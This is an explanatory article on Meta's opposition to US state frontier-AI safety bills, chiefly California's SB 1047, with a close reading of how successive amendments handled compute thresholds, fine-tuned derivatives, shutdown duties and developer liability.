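# Meta's opposition to US state bills on frontier AI, from SB 1047 onward

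## The bills, the models they cover and how a company's position is known

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops large AI models. Since June 2024 it has argued, both directly and through industry associations, against state bills that would impose safety duties on developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. The dispute began with California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws. Meta's central objection to SB 1047 was that it would hold a company that publishes a model responsible for what other people do with modified copies. Judging that objection requires knowing how companies build and release models, and how the law distinguishes between duties, penalties and liability for damage.

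### Training compute, open weights and fine-tuning

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. The usual measure of a model's scale is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is

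training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. One with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^26.

Both California bills and New York's law set the threshold between those two examples, at 10^26 operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text that went to the governor, added a second condition, that the computing power cost more than 100 million dollars. It also defined a large computing cluster as one that could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster with exactly that capacity would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the threshold.

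Compute is a convenient measure for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is also a crude measure of danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) records the criticism that SB 1047's threshold could come to cover routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. The bill would have let a state agency revise the compute figures every year, but not replace compute with another measure.

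California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the successor to SB 1047, dropped the cost test and put its heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. Meta's revenue is many times that amount, so whether it falls in this group depends on how much compute it uses to train its models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists Meta among roughly five to eight companies that fall under SB 53. The same article puts the compute threshold several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. That is hard to reconcile with its own list and with New York's expectation that OpenAI and Anthropic will register under an identical threshold.

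A developer can offer a finished model in two ways. One is to keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. Every request then passes through machines the developer controls, so it can filter what users ask, cut off an abuser or withdraw the model. The other is to publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. People with suitable hardware can then run and change it without the developer's knowledge.

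The most important way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of the original training because it starts from weights that already work. Hospitals, law firms and university groups use it to adapt a general model to a particular task or language. It can also weaken a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests. SB 1047 counted fine-tuning as one kind of "post-training modification", along with giving a model new tools, removing its safeguards and building it into other software.

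A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. People who have downloaded the files can run them offline and share them, even if the developer deletes the official download page. A corrected version helps only where people choose to install it. The drafters of SB 1047 made one allowance for this. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of models and copies they controlled. An open-weight developer therefore has to take nearly all its precautions before release, so a rule about later modifications burdens it more than it burdens a company that sells access to its models.

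Meta's Llama models were the main American open-weight line in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their leading models to themselves.

### The four bills

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), summarised the bill as requiring developers to put safeguards and policies in place to prevent "critical harms". In the final text, these harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

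After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's SB 53 was meant to put its recommendations into law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch. The Carnegie Endowment sees the same shift across the states, with legislators moving from liability towards transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047.

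New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has two versions. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, with penalties that Brookings puts at up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, a New York practice called a chapter amendment. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the agreed penalties were 1 million and 3 million dollars. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives 27 March 2026 as the date Hochul signed the final version.

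Illinois followed in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* date the signing to 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July. All three firms highlight the yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

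| Bill | Dates | What it asks of developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Introduced 7 February 2024; passed the Senate 21 May and the Assembly 28 August; veto 29 September 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms; test before release; follow a written safety protocol; hire a yearly auditor | Never took effect |
| SB 53, California | Signed 29 September 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
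| RAISE Act, New York | Passed June 2025; signed 19 December 2025; final version signed 27 March 2026 | Publish a safety framework and model reports; register with the state; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Registration open since 10 November 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed July 2026 | Disclose safety practices; report serious incidents; undergo a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

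On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

Congress could still override state AI laws, which lawyers call federal pre-emption, but it has not done so. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts of the past year, none of which is a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let more protective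 state laws stand. The matter was still open at the start of December, when a Washington panel debated it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### Duty, penalty and liability

If a city orders builders to fence their excavations, they have a duty to do so. If a builder leaves a pit open, the city may fine him even if nobody has fallen in. This fine is a penalty. If a passer-by falls in, the builder may have to pay for the injury, which is liability for damage. Liability usually depends on fault, so a builder who put up a sound fence would owe nothing to someone who cut through it. Under strict liability, he would owe compensation however careful he had been.

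SB 1047 provided for penalties and damages, and its core duty would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep covered models and certain modified copies from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Reasonable care meant the care that a prudent developer would take in the circumstances. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. A catastrophe alone would not have proved a breach. A court judging a developer's care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how that protocol compared with those of developers of similar models, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer could not have known in advance that a given set of precautions would suffice.

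The main penalty applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. A model trained from scratch was covered only if its training cost over 100 million dollars, so the maximum penalty for a first violation started at about 10 million dollars. The Attorney General could also seek monetary and punitive damages. Another clause voided contract terms that shifted this liability to users in exchange for access to the developer's products, which limited how far a company could protect itself through its model's licence.

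SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information, make reports and follow their own frameworks. A large frontier developer that breaches the act faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. The act does not provide damages for people harmed by a model. Their claims rest on other law, which SB 53 expressly preserves, as SB 1047 would have done. Schwartz notes that private parties cannot sue under the RAISE Act either.

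Liability law for AI is also changing, in more than one direction. Since January 2026, according to the National Law Review, a California defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system has not been able to argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. A Texas act that took effect the same day protects a defendant when a third party uses its AI system in a way the act prohibits. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have freed a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

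The complaint that a bill makes developers "liable" for other people's misuse can mean that they must take precautions against misuse, that the state can fine them for not doing so, or that they must pay for any damage that follows. Having to take precautions is a much lighter burden than having to pay for the damage.

### What counts as Meta's position

A letter on company paper, signed by a named executive and addressed to a legislator, is the best evidence of what a company was prepared to argue. Its date matters because each letter concerns a particular version of a bill, and bills change. In April 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the 20 March version of SB 1047, which preceded the final version by five months and several rounds of amendment. An objection that was accurate when the company wrote it may have been out of date by the vote. A letter also doesn't show which of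 its arguments mattered most inside the company.

Testimony at a hearing is also on the record, and a witness pressed by legislators may concede a point that a letter would have left out. Testimony counts as the company's own position only if the witness appears for the company and not for a coalition. A spokesperson's statement to a newspaper shows the company's public position on a given day. Such statements are often two sentences long, the reporter chooses what to print, and a company that says "we have concerns" can still support the bill later.

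A trade group's position is weaker evidence of any one member's position. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), attributes the veto of SB 1047 to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. That is CCIA's reading, and an outsider cannot tell from it which members agree or how strongly. Developers did differ over these bills. Brookings reports that Anthropic endorsed the final SB 53, while OpenAI and Google did not oppose it but stressed the need for federal pre-emption. A trade group's silence is even weaker evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that CCIA was not among nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act, but this does not show that CCIA opposed it.

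Press reports of private lobbying can reveal positions that a company would rather not defend in public. Their reliability depends on whether the reporter has documents or only unnamed sources, who may have their own interests. Official lobbying disclosures are better evidence that a company lobbied, but they commonly list the bills and the spending without showing which side the company took.

Six groups recur in the record. TechNet, CCIA and NetChoice are national industry associations, and Meta has been a member of each. Chamber of Progress, a policy group that describes itself as centre-left, has had Meta as a corporate partner. It says its partners have no vote or veto over its positions, so its letters are weaker evidence of Meta's view than those of an ordinary association. Tech:NYC represents technology companies in New York, and Meta, then called Facebook, helped to found it in 2016.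 Meta has the closest tie to the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that it launched with IBM in December 2023 to promote open AI development. This account of Meta's ties is based on general knowledge of the industry, not dated membership rolls. Because companies join and leave, a past membership does not establish that Meta belonged to a group when the group sent a particular letter. Even membership at the time would not show that Meta approved the text.

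## Meta's letter of June 2024 against SB 1047

On 25 June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Senator Wiener a five-page letter criticising SB 1047. The next day, in POLITICO's California newsletter, Korte and Gardiner's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reported that the letter had also gone to Governor Newsom's staff and key lawmakers, and described it as the first time Meta had spoken out about state AI regulation. For months the company had followed the bill closely while trade groups such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress did most of the talking. A week before the letter, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed both groups and CCIA among the bill's registered opponents, but not Meta.

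The available evidence of the letter's contents consists of about a dozen sentences and phrases, quoted in the press, from its five pages. An objection that newspapers quoted with little reasoning may therefore have been argued more fully in the letter.

Sherman wrote that Meta shared Wiener's aim of advancing "the safe and responsible development of the most capable AI models", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The press reports quote no amendment or alternative that he asked for. He did remark that industry and governments were already working out together which benchmarks and testing frameworks to use, which hints at waiting without requesting it. A coalition of trade associations had been more explicit in May, when it urged legislators to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal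 standards agency, finish its work first, in a letter published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). By August, Kevin McKinley, who led Meta's public policy work in California, was calling SB 1047 a hard bill to "red line and fix", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

### A letter five days after an amendment

The legislature amended the bill on 5 June, 20 June and 3 July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. When Sherman wrote, the current version was five days old and contained a substantial rewrite by the privacy committee, which had approved the bill by eight votes to none on 18 June. If Meta drafted its five-page letter over several weeks, it could easily have had the earlier version in mind. Several of the quoted passages fit the 5 June text better than the 20 June text, though they do not settle which version Meta was addressing.

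Sherman's broadest charge was that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" artificial intelligence. The 5 June text gave him some grounds for this. It included a "limited duty exemption", which freed developers from most of the bill's duties if they certified that their model had no hazardous capability. Developers were supposed to decide this before training, when there was no model to examine. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22". The privacy committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it.

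The 20 June text required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol before training, then assess the finished model before using it commercially or releasing it. This order was more workable, but developers still had to name suitable tests for a model that did not yet exist. They could revise the protocol later and had to review it every year.

The committee also questioned compute as a measure of danger. It noted that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. It wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Its remedy was to let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the compute thresholds from 2027. Sherman's charge of misunderstanding was fair for parts of the earlier draft,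 but by the time he made it, the legislature had corrected the most obvious mistake and provided a way to correct another.

### Standards that did not exist

Sherman objected that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing it called for. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different people test different models and compare the results. Sherman was making one claim about the law and another about the state of the science, and one is better supported than the other.

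Meta's description of the bill closely matched the 5 June text, which required developers to implement all "covered guidance". This included relevant guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division, as well as industry best practices. The Division did not yet exist and NIST had not finished its guidance, so developers would have had to commit to rules that had not yet been written.

The committee removed this obligation. The 20 June text said only that a developer "shall consider" applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting bodies. The developer would choose its own tests, but its protocol had to identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The protocol also had to state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider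 to check whether the developer had followed them, and describe the testing in enough detail for others to repeat it. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the central duty in the same terms in July.

By 25 June, the bill required developers to meet a vague standard, though not an outside one. Developers picked the tests, but a court could later decide that those tests had not been sufficient. The bill said only that "reasonable assurance" did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, called that definition open-ended. It asked the legislature to consult academics, businesses and open-source programmers and spell out what it expected of developers.

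Two provisions reduced the risk to a careful developer. Damages and shutdown orders required actual harm or an imminent threat, as did the main penalty in the final text. The bill also directed the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions, based on much the same factors that the final text later gave courts for judging reasonable care. A developer that matched its competitors' best practice would have had a good, though not guaranteed, defence.

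Sherman's claim about the science was broadly right but too absolute, because some public tests did exist. Meta itself had released a set of cybersecurity tests, CyberSecEval, in December 2023. In March 2024, researchers including a team at the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, published a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Such tests measure what a model knows or is willing to write. None came with an agreed score below which a developer, auditor or court could call a model safe. A company worried about liability would most have wanted such a score.

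Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same criticism. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the guidance the bill relied on did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In another letter, to the Speaker of the California Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and described the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out SB 1047 as "significantly underdeveloped". Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, so she had constituents on the industry's side. But her committee has jurisdiction over AI and had held many hearings on its risks, which gives her account of the science more weight than a company's.

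If testing methods are immature, a legislature can reasonably act without waiting for them to improve, by making developers justify the tests they choose instead of writing any particular test into law. The 20 June text did this. The privacy committee pointed out that the bill's assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, and procedures that the developers "already claim to implement". Leading AI companies, including Meta, had made voluntary testing commitments to the White House in 2023. Companies that could test well enough to keep those commitments could also describe their tests in a protocol.

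The weak point in this reply is that breaking a voluntary promise carries no legal penalty, so a company might willingly run the best tests available and still object to paying damages if the tests proved inadequate. In July 2024, a month after Sherman's letter, NIST also published some of the missing guidance, a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models.

### Obligations on open-source providers

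Sherman wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". A San Francisco Chronicle report, which GovTech republished as *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, quotes a similar complaint about "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who could be held responsible for how someone else used their work. The main issue was developers' responsibility for modified copies of their models. The privacy committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across all the fine-tuning the bill allowed for. Other duties in the bill also affected a company differently if it published its model weights.

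Of the bill's duties, the one to be able to shut a model down most alarmed open-source programmers. Earlier versions defined it with an exclusion for certain licensed copies, and the Chamber of Commerce found that exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The June rewrite limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, and the final text kept that limit. The committee wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch, which was an accurate reading of the text.

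One of the bill's less noticed duties was harder to reconcile with open release. A developer had to make sure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that people could trace a model's actions, and those of its derivatives, back to it. An open-weight developer has no record of what strangers do with its model. The qualification would probably have excused such a developer from doing the impossible, but left some uncertainty about what it still had to do.

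The developer also had to certify its compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, while the model remained in commercial or public use. A company selling access could have ended that duty by withdrawing the model, but an open-weight developer perhaps could not, because the bill did not make clear whether copies outside the developer's control counted. Both duties would have been manageable with careful drafting. They lend some support to Sherman's word "disproportionate", but less to "unrealistic".

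### Startups

Sherman told lawmakers that startups and small businesses were critical to California's economy and that SB 1047 "would undermine their ability to compete and succeed in the AI marketplace". Wiener replied the same day: "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." He added that the Attorney General would enforce the law only in limited and extreme circumstances. The two men were mostly addressing different issues, Wiener which companies would have legal duties and Sherman the effect on companies that built on other people's models.

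Wiener said at a town hall, covered in Transformer's *Wiener*, that the bill focused on the "absolute largest models". This was true of its legal duties, which would have applied to almost no startups because few could afford to train a model above the bill's compute and cost thresholds. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that the law firm Morgan Lewis later judged the requirements "less likely to impact AI startups, at least in the near term".

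Some small companies voiced fears that went well beyond the bill's text. The head of Benchmark Labs, a San Diego firm that makes weather forecasts with AI, told reporters that he could become liable if an arsonist used one of his forecasts. For that to happen, his company would have had to spend over $100 million training a single model, and the fire would have had to amount to a critical harm. The June text also excluded harms that resulted from information already available to the public.

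Still, the claim that the bill didn't cover startups rested on a prediction that they wouldn't spend enough to train a very large model. The bill had no exemption based on a company's size or age, so a startup that trained such a model would have had the same duties as Meta.

The 20 June text also had a second route to coverage, with no dollar threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost

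0.3 × $100 million = $30 million

and less if computing prices had fallen since the original training. Few startups would spend that much adapting one model. But the privacy committee's statement that the bill's requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train" overlooked this route. It was true of the original model but not necessarily of the fine-tuner's own spending.

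From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could also have changed the amount of fine-tuning that triggered coverage, though the bill required it to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards and to target the models that posed the greatest risk. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argued in August that a movable threshold could reach small companies. This concern was legitimate, but it applied to a future regulation rather than to the bill's duties as of June 2024.

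Sherman wrote that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". His own argument did not depend on the bill covering startups. In Korte and Gardiner's summary, he reasoned that a developer that feared liability would stop publishing its weights, and the market could narrow to a handful of models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* explains that many small companies build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. If the best new models were closed, these companies would have to pay for access on the owner's terms or use older open models.

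Wiener's reply did not answer this. A law can make open release less attractive without banning it, and a rule can hurt a startup it never applies to. But the quoted passages do not show how large the effect would have been. The models that startups were using in June 2024 were below the threshold and would have stayed available. Llama 3.1, which Meta released four weeks after the letter, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train by Meta's count, so it too would have been well below the threshold.

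The loss would have begun only with a later generation of models, and only if developers responded as Sherman expected. Meta knew better than anyone how it would probably respond, but it also had an interest in making legislators believe that it would hold its models back. The prediction is therefore some evidence, but it can't be accepted without question.

### Innovation in California

Sherman's letter argued that SB 1047 would "deter AI innovation in California" when the state should be promoting it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The Chronicle reported that Meta also argued the bill would drive companies out of the state to escape its requirements.

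The argument that developers would leave California does not fit the bill's text, which defined a developer by the training it carried out and did not mention where it had its headquarters. Wiener told the Chronicle that the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Moving an office to Texas would therefore not have helped a developer that still wanted Californian customers. Wiener also recalled that companies had made similar threats over the state's privacy law and had not carried them out. That precedent is a reason to discount the threat, but a limited one, because accepting liability for a catastrophe is a different burden from obeying a privacy law.

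The bill could have deterred developers in other ways. A developer might have delayed a release, moved money from research to audits, or kept its weights private. Developers would have paid fees to fund the Frontier Model Division, and from 2028 they would have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The paperwork was probably a minor expense compared with a training cost of at least $100 million. Uncertainty about liability could have cost more, but neither the passages quoted from Sherman's letter nor Wiener's reply included an estimate.

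Some outside experts shared Meta's concern. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill was vetoed, so his prediction could not be tested. The bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and startups access to hardware they could not afford. A fair estimate of the bill's effect on innovation would need to include that benefit as well as the burdens.

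The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes two further objections from a letter by Sherman to lawmakers, very probably the same one. He wrote that the bill would make "the AI ecosystem less safe" and "introduce regulatory fragmentation". The usual argument for the first objection is that many people can inspect an open model and find its faults. The privacy committee accepted that openness allows independent scrutiny but observed that it also makes a model easier to alter for harmful purposes. Which effect matters more is an empirical question. The second objection had some merit, because state laws can differ from one another. Wiener answered that he had no confidence in the federal government to act.

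### Were the requirements onerous?

A week before Sherman's letter, the privacy committee had concluded that "SB 1047's requirements are not onerous." It called risk assessment before release the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect of the industry. It also rejected claims that the bill created a licensing system or banned models above a certain size. The bill's text supports the committee on both points. No agency had to approve a model before release, although the mandatory audits due in 2028 would have given private auditors a gatekeeping role.

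The word "onerous" involves more judgement. The committee was assessing a bill that it had just rewritten, and it argued mostly from the number of companies affected and the familiarity of the tasks. It said little about what would happen to a company that performed those tasks but whose model was still used to cause a disaster. The June text allowed courts to hold defendants jointly and severally liable, which means that each can have to pay the whole sum if the others cannot. A malicious user was unlikely to have much money, so a developer with Meta's resources might have had to pay most or all of the damages.

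Wiener ended his reply by warning that some in the technology industry opposed "any and all forms of AI regulation". He also complained of misinformation, particularly the claim that developers would go to prison if their models caused harm. Critics associated with Y Combinator, a startup investor, had made that claim, and Wiener does not attribute it to Meta in the quoted passages. Unlike the opponents Wiener described, Sherman professed support for the bill's goals, but he offered no concrete counterproposal, which left Wiener little to negotiate over. One week later, the Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill by nine votes to one, according to FastDemocracy.

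## What SB 1047 made a developer answer for when others changed its model

Sherman's complaint about open-source providers was essentially about what a company is responsible for when someone else alters a model it has published and the altered copy contributes to a disaster. SB 1047's rule on modified copies kept changing. LegiScan lists twelve versions of the bill between 7 February and 3 September 2024, and the legislature rewrote that rule on 5 June, on 20 June and again in August. Meta's objection fits the spring text best and the final text least, but Sherman wrote before the final text existed.

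### Spring 2024: any copy, however altered

The 8 April version of SB 1047 defined a derivative model as a "modified or unmodified copy" of another model, or a model combined with other software. The only exception was an "entirely independently trained" model. A copy therefore remained a derivative, and the original developer's responsibility, no matter how much further training another company gave it.

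Most duties fell on the developer of the original model. Before releasing it, the developer needed "reasonable safeguards and requirements" to stop anyone from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm, or from creating a derivative that caused one. The developer also had to set reasonable requirements for people who built derivatives, presumably through its licence. It could not release the model while there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use a derivative to cause a critical harm.

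A developer could avoid most of this by making a "positive safety determination", the forerunner of the limited duty exemption. To make one, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. The bill counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out, so a model that was dangerous only after such fine-tuning would not have qualified.

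The shutdown duty was the broadest. A full shutdown meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every machine in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", and "person" included any individual or company. Unless its model qualified for the exemption, an open-weight developer could not have met that duty once other people had the model's files.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March text, puts the maximum penalty at 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. A court could also order a developer to delete the model's weights, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat. The order would not have affected copies that others had already downloaded.

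### June 2024: a point at which responsibility moves

On 5 June the California Legislature first limited what counted as a derivative model, excluding any model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, put this change under the heading "The Big Fix". The legislature also narrowed the shutdown duty to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster.

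Under the 25 percent rule, the original developer was no longer responsible for a heavily retrained copy of its model, but the rule did not make clear who was. The copy stopped being a derivative, yet it became a covered model in its own right only if it met the general test of more than 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars. If a court had counted only the new training towards that test, many such models would have had no responsible developer. The rule also depended on a number that companies often keep secret, so original developers had to give anyone able to fine-tune their models enough information to work out whether their fine-tuning had exceeded the 25 percent threshold.

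The rewrite of 20 June replaced the percentage with a fixed amount. A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer was responsible for it. The Assembly privacy committee wrote that responsibility "switches over" when fine-tuning reaches that amount. The result then became a new covered model, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer, with the full set of duties.

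The two rules set the same threshold for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For models trained with more, the fixed amount moved responsibility away from the original developer after less fine-tuning. A model trained with 10^27 operations would have needed 2.5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning for responsibility to shift under the 25 percent rule, and about an eighth of that after the 20 June change. That change had therefore somewhat weakened Meta's objection five days before Sherman sent it.

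The committee tightened other parts of the rule. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties even if the original developer still owned them, so a company could have copied its own model onto new hardware and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives. The old release ban also used the word "refrain", which the committee looked up in a dictionary. It concluded that the ban arguably required a developer only to try not to release a dangerous model. Under the new wording, a developer "shall not" release a model if there is an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "can cause or enable a critical harm".

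The maximum penalty was now 10 percent of the market price of the compute used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. Under the 20 June text, the penalty could apply even if the violation caused no harm. On 3 July, eight days after Sherman's letter, the California Legislature added the clause that voided contract terms shifting liability to users.

The privacy committee had its own doubts about the 3 × 10^25 figure. It compared leaked and possibly unreliable specifications for GPT-4, which suggested about 13 trillion tokens of training data, with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times less data. The original developer would have had to answer for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the minimum training compute of a covered model, when a tiny fraction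 of that could alter how the model behaved. "It is not clear that this is possible", the committee wrote, so the people who wrote the threshold did not claim to know that a developer could meet the duty. The comparison doesn't prove that the duty was impossible to meet, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without giving it a new ability to help build a weapon.

### The August amendments

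The legislature amended the bill twice more, on 19 and 22 August. The enrolled bill, the text that went to Newsom, differs from the July version in several ways that affect modified copies.

| | 8 April | 20 June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified copies the original developer answered for | Any copy, however altered | Copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP | The same compute limit, with a 10 million dollar cost test added |
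| Safeguards | "reasonable safeguards and requirements" | "reasonable safeguards" | "reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" |
| Release ban | "refrain from" release if someone may be able to use a derivative to cause critical harm | No release if the model or a derivative "can cause or enable" it | No release if the model or a derivative "will cause or materially enable" it |
| Shutdown | All copies held by any "person" | Derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
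| Maximum first penalty | 10 percent of development cost without labour (March text) | 10 percent of the price of training compute | The same, but only after harm or an imminent threat |

In every row, the August wording favours the developer at least as much as the June wording, though the definition of a derivative complicates the comparison. The change from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care mattered most for modified copies. Under the June wording, a developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model or a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk. For an open-weight developer, this meant vouching for models that other people would make. Reasonable care concerns the developer's own conduct, and a developer can take such care and still be wrong about what other people will do.

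Changing "can" to "will" in the release ban made it harder to block a release, because many useful technologies can contribute to a catastrophe in some chain of events. The phrase "materially enable" excluded trivial contributions. The California Legislature also changed the definition of critical harm to exclude harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model did not cause or materially enable.

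Some changes made the bill stricter. Yearly audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have had to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols. The changes also removed the privacy committee's Frontier Model Division. The Government Operations Agency would instead have revised the compute thresholds, subject to approval by a nine-member board that included one member from the open-source community.

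The $10 million test went into the definition of a covered model. After August, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer only if the work used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the compute would have cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 the agency could have lowered the compute figure but not the dollar figure, which would only have risen with inflation. This largely answered the fear that a movable threshold could one day reach small companies. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi accordingly told readers that the bill would not affect them unless they spent $100 million training a model, spent $10 million fine-tuning one, or rented out a very large computing cluster.

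### A gap in the final definition

The drafters put the same cost test into the definition of a derivative, where it made little sense. A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which, as reasonably assessed by the developer, exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, this excluded every fine-tune that cost less than $10 million. The original developer would have been responsible for someone else's $20 million modification but not for a $200 one. A fine-tune that used more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost less than $10 million met neither definition.

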